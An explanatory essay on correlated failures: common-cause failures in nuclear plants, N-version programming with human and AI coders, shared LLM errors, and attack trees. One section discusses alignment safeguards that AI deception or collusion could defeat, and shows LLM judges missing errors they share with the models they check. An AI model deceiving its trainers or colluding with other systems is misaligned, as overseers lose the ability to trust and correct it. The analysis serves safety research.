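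| Each fails with probability | Product | Geometric mean | Beta factor, β = 0.1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000032 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

Shared causes can also change how much a design decision helps. If the pumping station's failures are independent, giving each line its own supply lowers the probability of failure from 0.001009 to 0.000016, a factor of 63. With β = 0.1 for the pumps, the valves and the duplicated supplies, the same change lowers it from about 0.0013 to about 0.0004, a factor of roughly three.

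Samanta and Mitra cite early work by Fleming and Raabe, who examined six types of component and found that values of β clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. Fleming and Raabe suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of shared failures itself. Edwards and Watson rejected this, arguing that nobody had shown independent and shared failures to be similar in nature, so there was little reason to use a ratio involving both. Suppose that Q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, and better maintenance then removes two thirds of the independent failures but none of the shared ones. Q falls to 0.0004 while shared failures stay at 0.0001, so β rises to 0.25. An analyst who kept β at 0.1 would put shared failures at 0.00004 and wrongly conclude that maintenance had reduced them.

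The model also assumes that every shared cause makes every unit in the group fail. With β = 0.1, the probability that all the pumps fail together is about 0.0001, whether there are two, three or ten. Kelly and Hemphill tested the model on simulated failure records, where they knew the true probabilities. They call it valid for systems of two units and adequate for three, but in some cases it overestimated the probability of a joint failure by several orders of magnitude. They think it is popular because its estimates are conservative and because it is simple, since an expert without data has to guess only one number.

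In one alternative model, shocks strike the whole group, and each unit then fails independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, a shock disables every unit in a group of four only one time in sixteen. Atwood, who developed this model, found that it underestimated how often every unit failed, so he added "lethal" shocks that always disable them all. In Kelly and Hemphill's simulations, models of this kind did best when shared failures were extremely rare, but could underestimate the risk if real failures did not follow the assumed pattern.

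The IAEA recommends a β of 0.1 for a first pass. The analyst adds a common-cause event for each group of similar components, solves the tree, and then studies the groups that affect the result. Adding these events before solving the tree is important because software often discards cut sets with very low probabilities. It could discard the independent failure of three pumps when their shared failure would have dominated the result.

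### The alpha factors

For a group of three or more components, it helps to know how many fail at once. Alpha factors record this. If n₁ failure events involved one component, n₂ involved two, and so on up to the size of the group, m, then

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

For example, suppose that some plants each have three pumps, always test them together, and have recorded 100 failure events in total. Exactly one pump failed in 95 events, exactly two failed in 3, and all three failed in 2. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02.

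To use these figures in a fault tree, the analyst must convert shares of events into shares of pump failures. The 100 events involved 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures, six of them in triple failures. If a pump's total failure probability is 0.001, then all three fail from a shared cause with probability 0.001 × 6/107, or about 0.000056. Double failures also account for six of the 107, but each pump has two possible partners, so each pair fails with probability about 0.000028.

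The same records give a β of 12/107, or about 0.11, and hence a probability of 0.00011 that all three pumps fail, twice the alpha-factor result. If the station needs two working pumps, the beta factor instead gives too low a probability of station failure. Shared causes then disable the station if they disable any of the three pairs or all three pumps, which has a probability of 3 × 0.000028 + 0.000056, or about 0.00014. The beta factor still gives 0.00011 because it excludes failures of exactly two pumps. The IAEA warns that ignoring partial failures leads to an underestimate, though usually a small one.

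Two benchmark exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, led the IAEA to conclude that the choice of model matters little if analysts use consistent data. Kelly and Hemphill found that the beta factor can be wrong by orders of magnitude, which does not necessarily conflict with the IAEA's conclusion. Several of the other models express the same probabilities in different ways, whereas the beta factor discards information about how many components failed.

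*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha factors remain one of the two predominant methods in nuclear risk assessment. The paper, from Idaho National Laboratory, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the University of California, Los Angeles, gives an α₂ of 0.0107 for pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, so about one failure event in a hundred disables both. If plants test the two pumps together, and each fails with a probability of 0.001, both fail with a probability of about 0.00002. This is a fifth of the probability for β = 0.1, but about twenty times the product of their individual probabilities.

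Averages like this hide large differences between causes. For the same pumps, α₂ is 0.0152 for failures due to design and 0.0347 for those due to the environment. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) gives 0.219 for extreme environmental stress across all types of component, compared with an overall average of 0.0205. A β of 0.1 would not be cautious for such failures.

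Wishart and colleagues doubt that a statistical model should handle these failures at all. Debris that blocks a plant's water intake can force the reactor to shut down and also disable the pumps that should then cool it. A model that treats the pump failures as random events after an unrelated shutdown misses this connection. They would have analysts model the pump failures as consequences of the debris, just as analysts would model failures caused by a fire or an earthquake.

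It is also hard to say what caused a failure. Wishart and colleagues retell an example in which a pump fails because of high humidity. A steam leak had made the room humid, and maintenance workers had not properly sealed the pump's control cabinet. The database accepts only one cause, usually the most immediate. Its "unknown" category contains about 438 independent failures but only two common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues suspect that this gap reflects how people record failures rather than a real difference, perhaps because analysts spend more time on failures that disable several components.

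Recorded common-cause events are also becoming rarer. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 a year at American reactors in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves analysts with less data for their estimates, especially when they divide the events by component and cause. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning that the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the central value. Wishart and colleagues would replace those estimates with expert judgment.

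### How much the shared causes add

If each line of the pumping station has its own supply and β is 0.1 for every type of part, the fault tree has 12 minimal cut sets. Three are common-cause events, one each for the pumps, the valves and the supplies, with a combined probability of 0.0004. The other nine are pairs of independent failures, such as a pump in one line and a valve in the other. They add 0.000013, or about 3 per cent of the total. Leaving out the common-cause events would therefore make the result about 32 times too low.

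When both lines share one supply, leaving out the common-cause events lowers the station's calculated probability of failure only from about 0.0013 to about 0.0010, because the supply alone accounts for about three quarters of the total. For the duplicated pumps and valves, the same omission lowers the calculated probability that they disable the station from 0.00031 to 0.000007, which is about 42 times too low.

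### Two reactors on one site

Shared causes also matter when analysts assess several reactors together. Risk assessments have usually covered one reactor at a time, but the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan drew attention to accidents that damage several at once. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, report results for a site with two nearly identical reactors. They estimate that accidents damage a given reactor's core 0.000125 times per year of operation and both cores 0.000013 times, so about one in ten accidents that damage a given reactor's core also damage the other's.

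Adding the two single-reactor frequencies estimates how often at least one reactor is damaged. The sum is 0.00025, about 5 per cent above the correct 0.000237, because it counts double accidents twice. But it does not show how often double accidents happen. Multiplying the two frequencies does not give that figure either, because they are expected numbers of events per year.

Cooper and Kuritzky start instead from events that can disturb both reactors, such as an earthquake or the loss of power from the grid. They take the minimal cut sets for one reactor and estimate how likely the other is to suffer damage too. For each cut set,

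frequency of double damage = F × p × (c + q − cq).

Here F is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, p is the probability that it damages the first reactor through this cut set, and q is the probability that it damages a reactor in any way. The coupling factor, c, is the probability that the cause of damage at the first reactor also affects the second. Suppose the initiating event is a grid failure that occurs once in a hundred years, p is 0.0005 and q is 0.001. If the reactors respond independently, c is 0 and the frequency of damage to both is 0.000000005 a year. If c is 0.2, the frequency is about 0.000001 a year, or 200 times as high.

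Cooper and Kuritzky use 0.2 for most common-cause failures and 1 for some very large groups of components and for certain operator actions. They chose these values to be cautious, because data on such failures are scarce. Ma and colleagues explain that the NRC's database covers each reactor separately, so it does not show how often one cause disables equipment at two reactors. Many analysts expect the coupling between reactors to be weaker than within one, and the NRC has warned that uncertainty in this area could lead to an overestimate. Idaho National Laboratory plans to search the records by site rather than by reactor, starting with diesel generators and the pumps and strainers that handle cooling water.

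Earthquakes account for 53 per cent of the double accidents in Cooper and Kuritzky's results. In the mildest band they consider, with ground accelerations of 0.1 to 0.3 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), about one earthquake in 20,000 damages both reactors. The share rises to 94 per cent between 1.5 and 2.5 g. Using a single correlation between the reactors for all earthquakes would hide this difference. The difference arises partly because the analysis often treats seismic failures at the two reactors as fully correlated. Cooper and Kuritzky say that preliminary calculations showed this assumption to be only slightly too cautious.

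### Failures that are only partly linked

Assuming full correlation is not always the cautious choice. *Evaluation of Correlated Failure Effects on Seismic Fragility Analysis* (Korlapati, Mehta and Isbiliroglu, 2026) describes the usual way to assess earthquake damage within a plant. Engineers sort similar components into families, estimate how much shaking the weakest member of each can survive, and assume that the whole family fails when that member does. They treat different families as independent.

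As with the flood walls, this weakest-link assumption is pessimistic for components that back each other up and optimistic when the plant needs all of them to work.

Korlapati and colleagues use the Reed–McCann procedure, which falls between these extremes. It separates what the components share, such as the response of the building they stand in, from what is particular to each. Suppose, as a simplified example, that soil conditions amplify the shaking in half of all earthquakes of a given size. A tank fails with probability 0.18 with amplification and 0.02 without it, so it fails with probability 0.1 overall. If two tanks fail independently once the soil conditions are fixed, both fail with probability (0.18² + 0.02²)/2 = 0.0164, compared with 0.01 under full independence and 0.1 under full dependence. The probability that at least one fails is 0.1836. The full procedure replaces the two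 soil conditions with a continuous range and also allows for shared uncertainty about how strong the components are.

They apply it to two electrical control centres on different floors of a plant. The weaker has a median capacity of 1.22 g, meaning it has an even chance of surviving shaking of that strength. The usual method gives the pair the same capacity. With partial correlation, the pair's median capacity, at which there is an even chance that both survive, falls to 1.13 g. For the supports of a steam generator, where the two weakest parts have capacities of 1.35 and 1.36 g, it falls to 1.23 g. When Korlapati and colleagues gave two components increasingly different capacities, the combined capacity moved closer to that of the weaker one. The weakest-link figure is therefore a good approximation when one component is much weaker than the rest, and most misleading when all are equally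 strong.

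## Do separately built safety measures fail independently?

Components in a power plant often fail together because they share something physical, such as an electrical supply, a building or a maintenance crew. Programs written by separate teams need not share anything physical, so a designer might expect them to fail independently. N-version programming, which dates from 1978, relies on this independence. Several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

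### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that no common test could remove shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of 241 results wrong.

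Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, gives 127 as the number of joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently.

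Even this tenfold excess understates the dependence, because it counts an input once whether two programs failed on it or eight. Knight and Leveson also list how many inputs made two programs fail, three programs fail and so on. Those counts imply that two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 inputs in a million on average, roughly 36 times the 0.36 that the product rule gives under independence.

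Majority voting still made failures rarer. The same counts imply that three programs picked at random, deciding by majority, would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, while the average single program failed 19 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about one in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also describe the gain as an order of magnitude, but they note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain is not guaranteed for a particular system.

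About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. But programs with the same mistake do not always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but more than one program failed because of it on only eight inputs. Another mistake concerned three points on a straight line, which can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Although one program failed 231 times for this reason and another only 37 times, their failures were perfectly dependent, because every input that made the second fail also made the first fail.

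The students' inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the common faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other programs. A shared education doesn't explain them either, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities. They also don't blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They are more cautious about how far the finding extends, because the programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem.

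### Why separate work does not produce independence

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why people who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. For any input, consider the proportion of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. Call this proportion the input's difficulty, θ. Two programmers who work separately will both fail on that input with probability θ × θ, so on any given input their failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over all the inputs that might come gives

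P(both fail) = average of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The product rule gives the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose that a tenth of inputs are hard, that each program has a 0.1 chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on a random input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the product rule gives 0.0001 for two programs failing together. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, because the input must be hard and both programs must then fail on it. This is ten times the product, and the difference of 0.0009 equals the variance of the failure probability across inputs. The chain rule also gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, because once one program has failed, the input must be hard, and the other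 program's chance of failing is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The same arithmetic applied to the two tanks in an earthquake, with soil conditions in place of difficulty. The programs have to solve the same problem, however separate the teams are.

The next table keeps each program's overall failure probability at 0.01 and changes only how concentrated the difficulty is.

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard input | Both programs fail | Multiple of the product |
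|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The table's rows run from independence at the top to perfect dependence at the bottom. Testing and debugging may well make programs' failures more dependent, since they remove the mistakes that ordinary inputs reveal and leave those that only unusual inputs reveal. Knight and Leveson suggest something similar as one possible reason why so many of the remaining faults were shared between programs.

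Adding programs still helps if some programmers would get the hard inputs right. If a tenth of inputs are hard and each program has a 0.1 chance of failing on them, three programs all fail together with probability 0.0001, and each further program divides this by ten. (The beta-factor model would leave it at 0.001 however many programs there were.) Majority voting, however, makes failure more likely on any input that most programmers would get wrong. If 60 per cent would get an input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong with probability 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as more programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the average program fails on two in ten thousand inputs and no input would be handled wrongly by more than a tenth of programmers. A voting system then needs 17 programs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, compared with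 five if the programs failed independently. They had to invent the distribution of difficulty for this example because nobody had measured one.

### Using different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the programs come from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the difficulty of an input depend on how a team works, for example on its programming language or its way of testing. For one program by method A and one by method B,

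P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the example with a tenth of inputs hard, suppose that each method has its own set of hard inputs. If the two sets are identical, both programs fail with probability 0.001, as before. If the sets have half their inputs in common, the probability is 0.0005. With a tenth in common it is 0.0001, the same as the product rule gives, and with none in common it is zero. Using different methods therefore makes joint failure less likely whenever the hard inputs differ at all, but it is less likely than under independence only if the sets overlap less than they would by chance.

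Littlewood and Miller looked for a negative correlation between the failures of programs built by different methods. They found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson programs and a negative one in programs from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors deliberately. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, and finding the negative correlation took 13 programs built by one method and 29 by another, which no real project will have. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Using different methods is therefore a sensible way to reduce joint failures, but it does not justify multiplying failure probabilities as if the failures were independent.

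Diversity can also make a system less safe. Suppose we can pair a program built by method A with either a second program built by method A or one built by method C, which fails on a fifth of all inputs, whether or not they are hard for A. The failures of A and C are independent, so both programs fail with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Two programs built by method A both fail with probability 0.001. The dependent pair is half as likely to fail because C fails so much more often than A.

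If the methods are equally good and one working program is enough, it is best to spread the programs evenly across the methods. Five programs built by three methods should be divided two, two and one rather than three, one and one. Majority voting has no such simple rule. For example, suppose there are three kinds of difficult input, and method A always fails on kinds 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3. A single program fails on two kinds, but a majority vote among three programs, one from each method, fails on all three because two of the methods fail on each kind.

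### Programs written by coding agents

The main objection to N-version programming used to be the cost of several teams. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs by themselves, have largely removed that objection. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), five agent systems running 23 language models repeated the 1986 experiment from its original specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

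On the million inputs that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, far more than the 115.36 that independence predicts. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences, which makes the excess look smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 coincidences, where independence predicts about 5.

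Of the 210 pairs among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these pairs came from different agent systems, and most were in different languages. The most common cause was a geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a misunderstanding of a clear requirement. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation fits it well, since many programmers, human or AI, find this problem hard.

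Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each decide by majority. Mean failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, which they call the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. But most of the improvement comes from outvoting the one very poor program, without which the average single program failed on about 173 inputs. Voting limited the effect of that program so well that no group failed on more than 419 inputs. It helped much less with the geometry mistake, because two programs that share it outvote the third. The share with no failures rose only from 56 per cent of programs to 68 per cent of groups. None of the 11 accepted programs by one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, ever failed, so using Codex alone would have been safer than voting.

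Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models each solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they counted a program as reliable on a problem if it passed all the remaining tests. The average program did so 88 per cent of the time. Majority voting raised this to 90 per cent with three programs and 91 per cent with five.

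Nogueira and colleagues compare the three-point gain with what the same programs would have gained if their failures had been independent. Groups of five achieved 0.44 of the gain expected under independence, which implies that independence would have taken them to roughly 95 per cent. Groups of three achieved 0.43. When all five programs came from the same model, the fraction was only 0.24. Programming language and prompt mattered much less than the choice of model, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

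Programs also failed together more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On ordinary tests, 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, compared with 72 per cent on edge cases, where the average excess was also larger. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed, so their percentages do not describe programming in general. They also used models weaker than today's best. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be just as correlated.

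### When language models give the same wrong answer

When two models both get a question wrong, comparing their answers reveals a problem only if the answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often the wrong answers are the same. In one set of results, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

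Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the differences between pairs of models are still informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

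Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy seems to conflict with that of Nogueira and colleagues, who found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but the two groups measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests a program failed, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and this would happen more often with better models.

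Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, which developers often have models do. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with the judge's own answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would also have given. For some judges, the overrating was particularly strong when the other model came from the same company. A judge used as a layer of protection is therefore least likely to catch the mistakes it shares with the model it is checking.

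### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Nobody can run a million catastrophes to see which safeguards against dangerous AI fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, therefore rely on argument. To judge how much protection defence in depth would give, they ask which conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for alignment, that is, for making AI systems behave as people intend:

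- Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the outputs they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the student will surpass the teacher.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
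- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker systems can do, and then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

The table's columns are seven conditions, and "Yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique. Safety may cost more than developers will pay. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Systems may learn early in training to feign good behaviour (deception), or may collude with each other. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave in many other areas (emergent misalignment). Checking a task may be no easier than doing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations (generalisation).

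| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
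| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they have almost the same weaknesses. All five conditions that could defeat human feedback could also defeat the other two, so according to this table, a developer who added both to human feedback would close none of its gaps. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because the only weakness they share is poor generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, and suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, whose high cost is likely to deter private companies. Six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour carrying over to new situations, so poor generalisation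 is one of the most pressing problems.

Each condition in the table resembles a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but the table has no probabilities. A "Yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Suppose a condition has a 0.1 chance of arising and two techniques are vulnerable to it. If each then fails with probability 0.1, independently of the other, the overall probability that both fail is 0.001. If each is certain to fail when the condition arises, that probability is 0.1. The table would have the same entries in both cases. The four programs that compared cosines had the same mistake but rarely failed together.

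Some techniques listed as sharing a weakness may fail under different conditions. The capability column covers both very high capability and sudden jumps in capability. According to Dung and Mai, human feedback fails when systems become too advanced for people to assess, even if they get there gradually. Weak-to-strong training is meant to work at any level of capability, but fails if one generation is too far ahead of the last. Both have a "Yes" in that column, but if progress were steady, weak-to-strong training might continue to work after human feedback had failed.

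The table can also make a combination of techniques look safer than it is, because it lists each condition separately. For example, collusion could defeat debate, and deception could defeat representation engineering. Neither condition threatens both techniques, but both could fail if the two conditions arose together. That may well happen, since a system that deceives its trainers is a likely candidate for collusion. The table also doesn't account for deliberate attackers, who would look for such combinations of conditions.

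Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and some entries in their table are open to dispute. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both. Nobody has yet used the two techniques with the fewest listed weaknesses to train a leading AI system. Human feedback has a long list of weaknesses partly because companies use it widely and researchers have had years to see it fail.

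## What changes when an attacker chooses where to strike?

A storm strikes every flood wall, weak or strong, while a burglar can look over a building and force only the weakest door. The burglar's choice changes how the failure probabilities combine, even if those probabilities are the same for the doors as for the walls.

Suppose a building has three doors, and a burglar who tries one of them gets through with probability 0.01 at the front, 0.05 at the side and 0.4 at the back. A burglar who knows these figures tries the back door, so the building holds with probability 0.6. The minimum rule gives exactly this value, the weakest door's probability of holding, because the burglar leaves the stronger doors alone. For flood walls in series, the rule gave only the most favourable value possible, because the storm could also break the stronger walls.

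If the burglar instead picked a door at random, the chance of getting in would be the average of the three figures, weighted by the probability of trying each door. With equal weights, it is 0.46/3, or about 0.153. Accidental damage that hits one part at random follows the same formula. Making the side door impossible to force would lower the equal-weight average to 0.137, but the informed burglar's chance would stay at 0.4.

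The minimum rule assumes that the burglar tries only one door and knows which is weakest. A burglar with time to try all three gets in with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 0.44, if the attempts are independent. A burglar who tries one door, identifying the weakest seven times in ten and otherwise picking one of the other two at random, gets in with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.289.

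The costs of defeating barriers in sequence add up. If a locked gate stands in front of the back door, the burglar has to defeat both. If the tools for the gate cost $200 and those for the door cost $300, the back route costs $500. An analyst who took the minimum of the two would put it at $200, but the minimum applies to a choice between complete routes.

### Attack trees

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described a way to track such routes. An attack tree resembles a fault tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and AND and OR nodes beneath it. In Schneier's example, thieves want to open a safe. They can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for a faulty installation. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires them to listen to a conversation AND get the owner to say the combination during it. To find the cheapest attack, the analyst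 gives each OR node the cost of its cheapest branch and each AND node the sum of its branches' costs.

In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays this person more, the price of a bribe rises to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is then the cheapest method.

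The weakest point also depends on who is attacking. Bored graduate students are unlikely to use bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals may pay a great deal and risk prison. Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. An attacker could record what the user typed far more easily than break the encryption, so longer encryption keys would barely have improved security, although people worried about key length.

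Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, turned the method into an algebra. They treat a tree as a list of complete attacks, each made up of basic steps. The analyst chooses one rule for OR and another for AND, and applies them from the bottom of the tree to the top. The order and grouping of branches must not affect either rule, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule. For cost, this means that

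x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z).

If these conditions hold, any two trees that describe the same attacks give the same answer. The first three rows below come from Mauw and Oostdijk, and the last two give the corresponding rules for the probability of success.

| What the analyst wants to know | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Minimum | Sum |
| Lowest skill that is enough for an attack | Minimum | Maximum |
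| Greatest possible damage | Maximum | Sum |
| Best chance of success with one attempt | Maximum | Product |
| Chance of success with several attempts | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | Product |

Both probability rows assume that the steps of an attack succeed independently. The last row also assumes that separate attempts succeed independently, and it is the only row that fails the distributive condition.

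### One tree with costs and probabilities

Suppose a thief wants a document from an office safe. The thief can either bribe a clerk or enter the building and open the safe by drilling it or picking its lock. The table starts with the four basic steps and then works up the tree.

| Step or goal | Lowest cost | Success, one attempt | Success, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe the clerk | $40,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
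| Enter the building | $10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drill the safe | $15,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pick the lock | $25,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open the safe (drill OR pick) | $15,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Burgle the office (enter AND open) | $25,000 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Get the document (bribe OR burgle) | $25,000 | 0.3 | 0.545 |

The cheapest attack is a burglary with a drill, which succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The attack most likely to succeed is bribery. To identify the weakest link, a defender therefore has to know whether the thief is short of money or has only one chance. No single attack has both values in the bottom row, a cost of $25,000 and a success probability of 0.3.

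The analyst could instead list the three complete attacks: bribe, enter and drill, enter and pick. Their costs are $40,000, $25,000 and $35,000, so the minimum is still $25,000. Their chances of success are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.25, so the best single attempt still has a 0.3 chance. But the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.58, compared with 0.545 in the tree. The chances differ because a thief who gets in tries both methods on the safe during one visit in the tree, whereas each burglary in the list starts with a fresh attempt to enter. The analyst has to decide which description is right, and whether a failed attempt would make the next one harder, for example because a clerk who refuses a bribe may call the police.

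Mauw and Oostdijk give the cost of defence as an example of a rule that fails the distributive condition. To stop one attack, the defender needs to block only its cheapest step, so AND takes the minimum. The defender must stop every attack, so OR adds. Suppose it costs $5,000 to secure the entrance and $4,000 each to protect the safe against drilling and against picking. Calculated up the tree, the cost of preventing a burglary is min(5,000, 4,000 + 4,000), or $5,000. Calculated from the list of attacks, it is $4,000 for each of the two burglaries, or $8,000 in total. The tree gives the correct cost because securing the entrance once stops both burglaries.

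Shared steps cause a similar problem. If one stolen key opens both the building and the safe, the theft of the key appears twice in the tree, and the sum rule adds its cost twice. The attack then looks more expensive than it is, and the office looks safer. Mauw and Oostdijk count repeated steps separately, and they note that counting each step once would require an AND rule that combines x with x to give x, which the maximum does but the sum does not. A shared electrical supply causes the same problem in fault trees, and cut sets resolve it. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* observes that many existing methods handle only certain measures or fail on trees with shared branches, and proposes more general ones.

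### How CVSS combines its ratings

Most organisations do not draw a tree for every flaw in their software. They rely on scores, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), version 3 was still the most widely used, although version 4 had appeared. For a flaw that affects only the component it belongs to and others under the same security authority, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives

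Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)),

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

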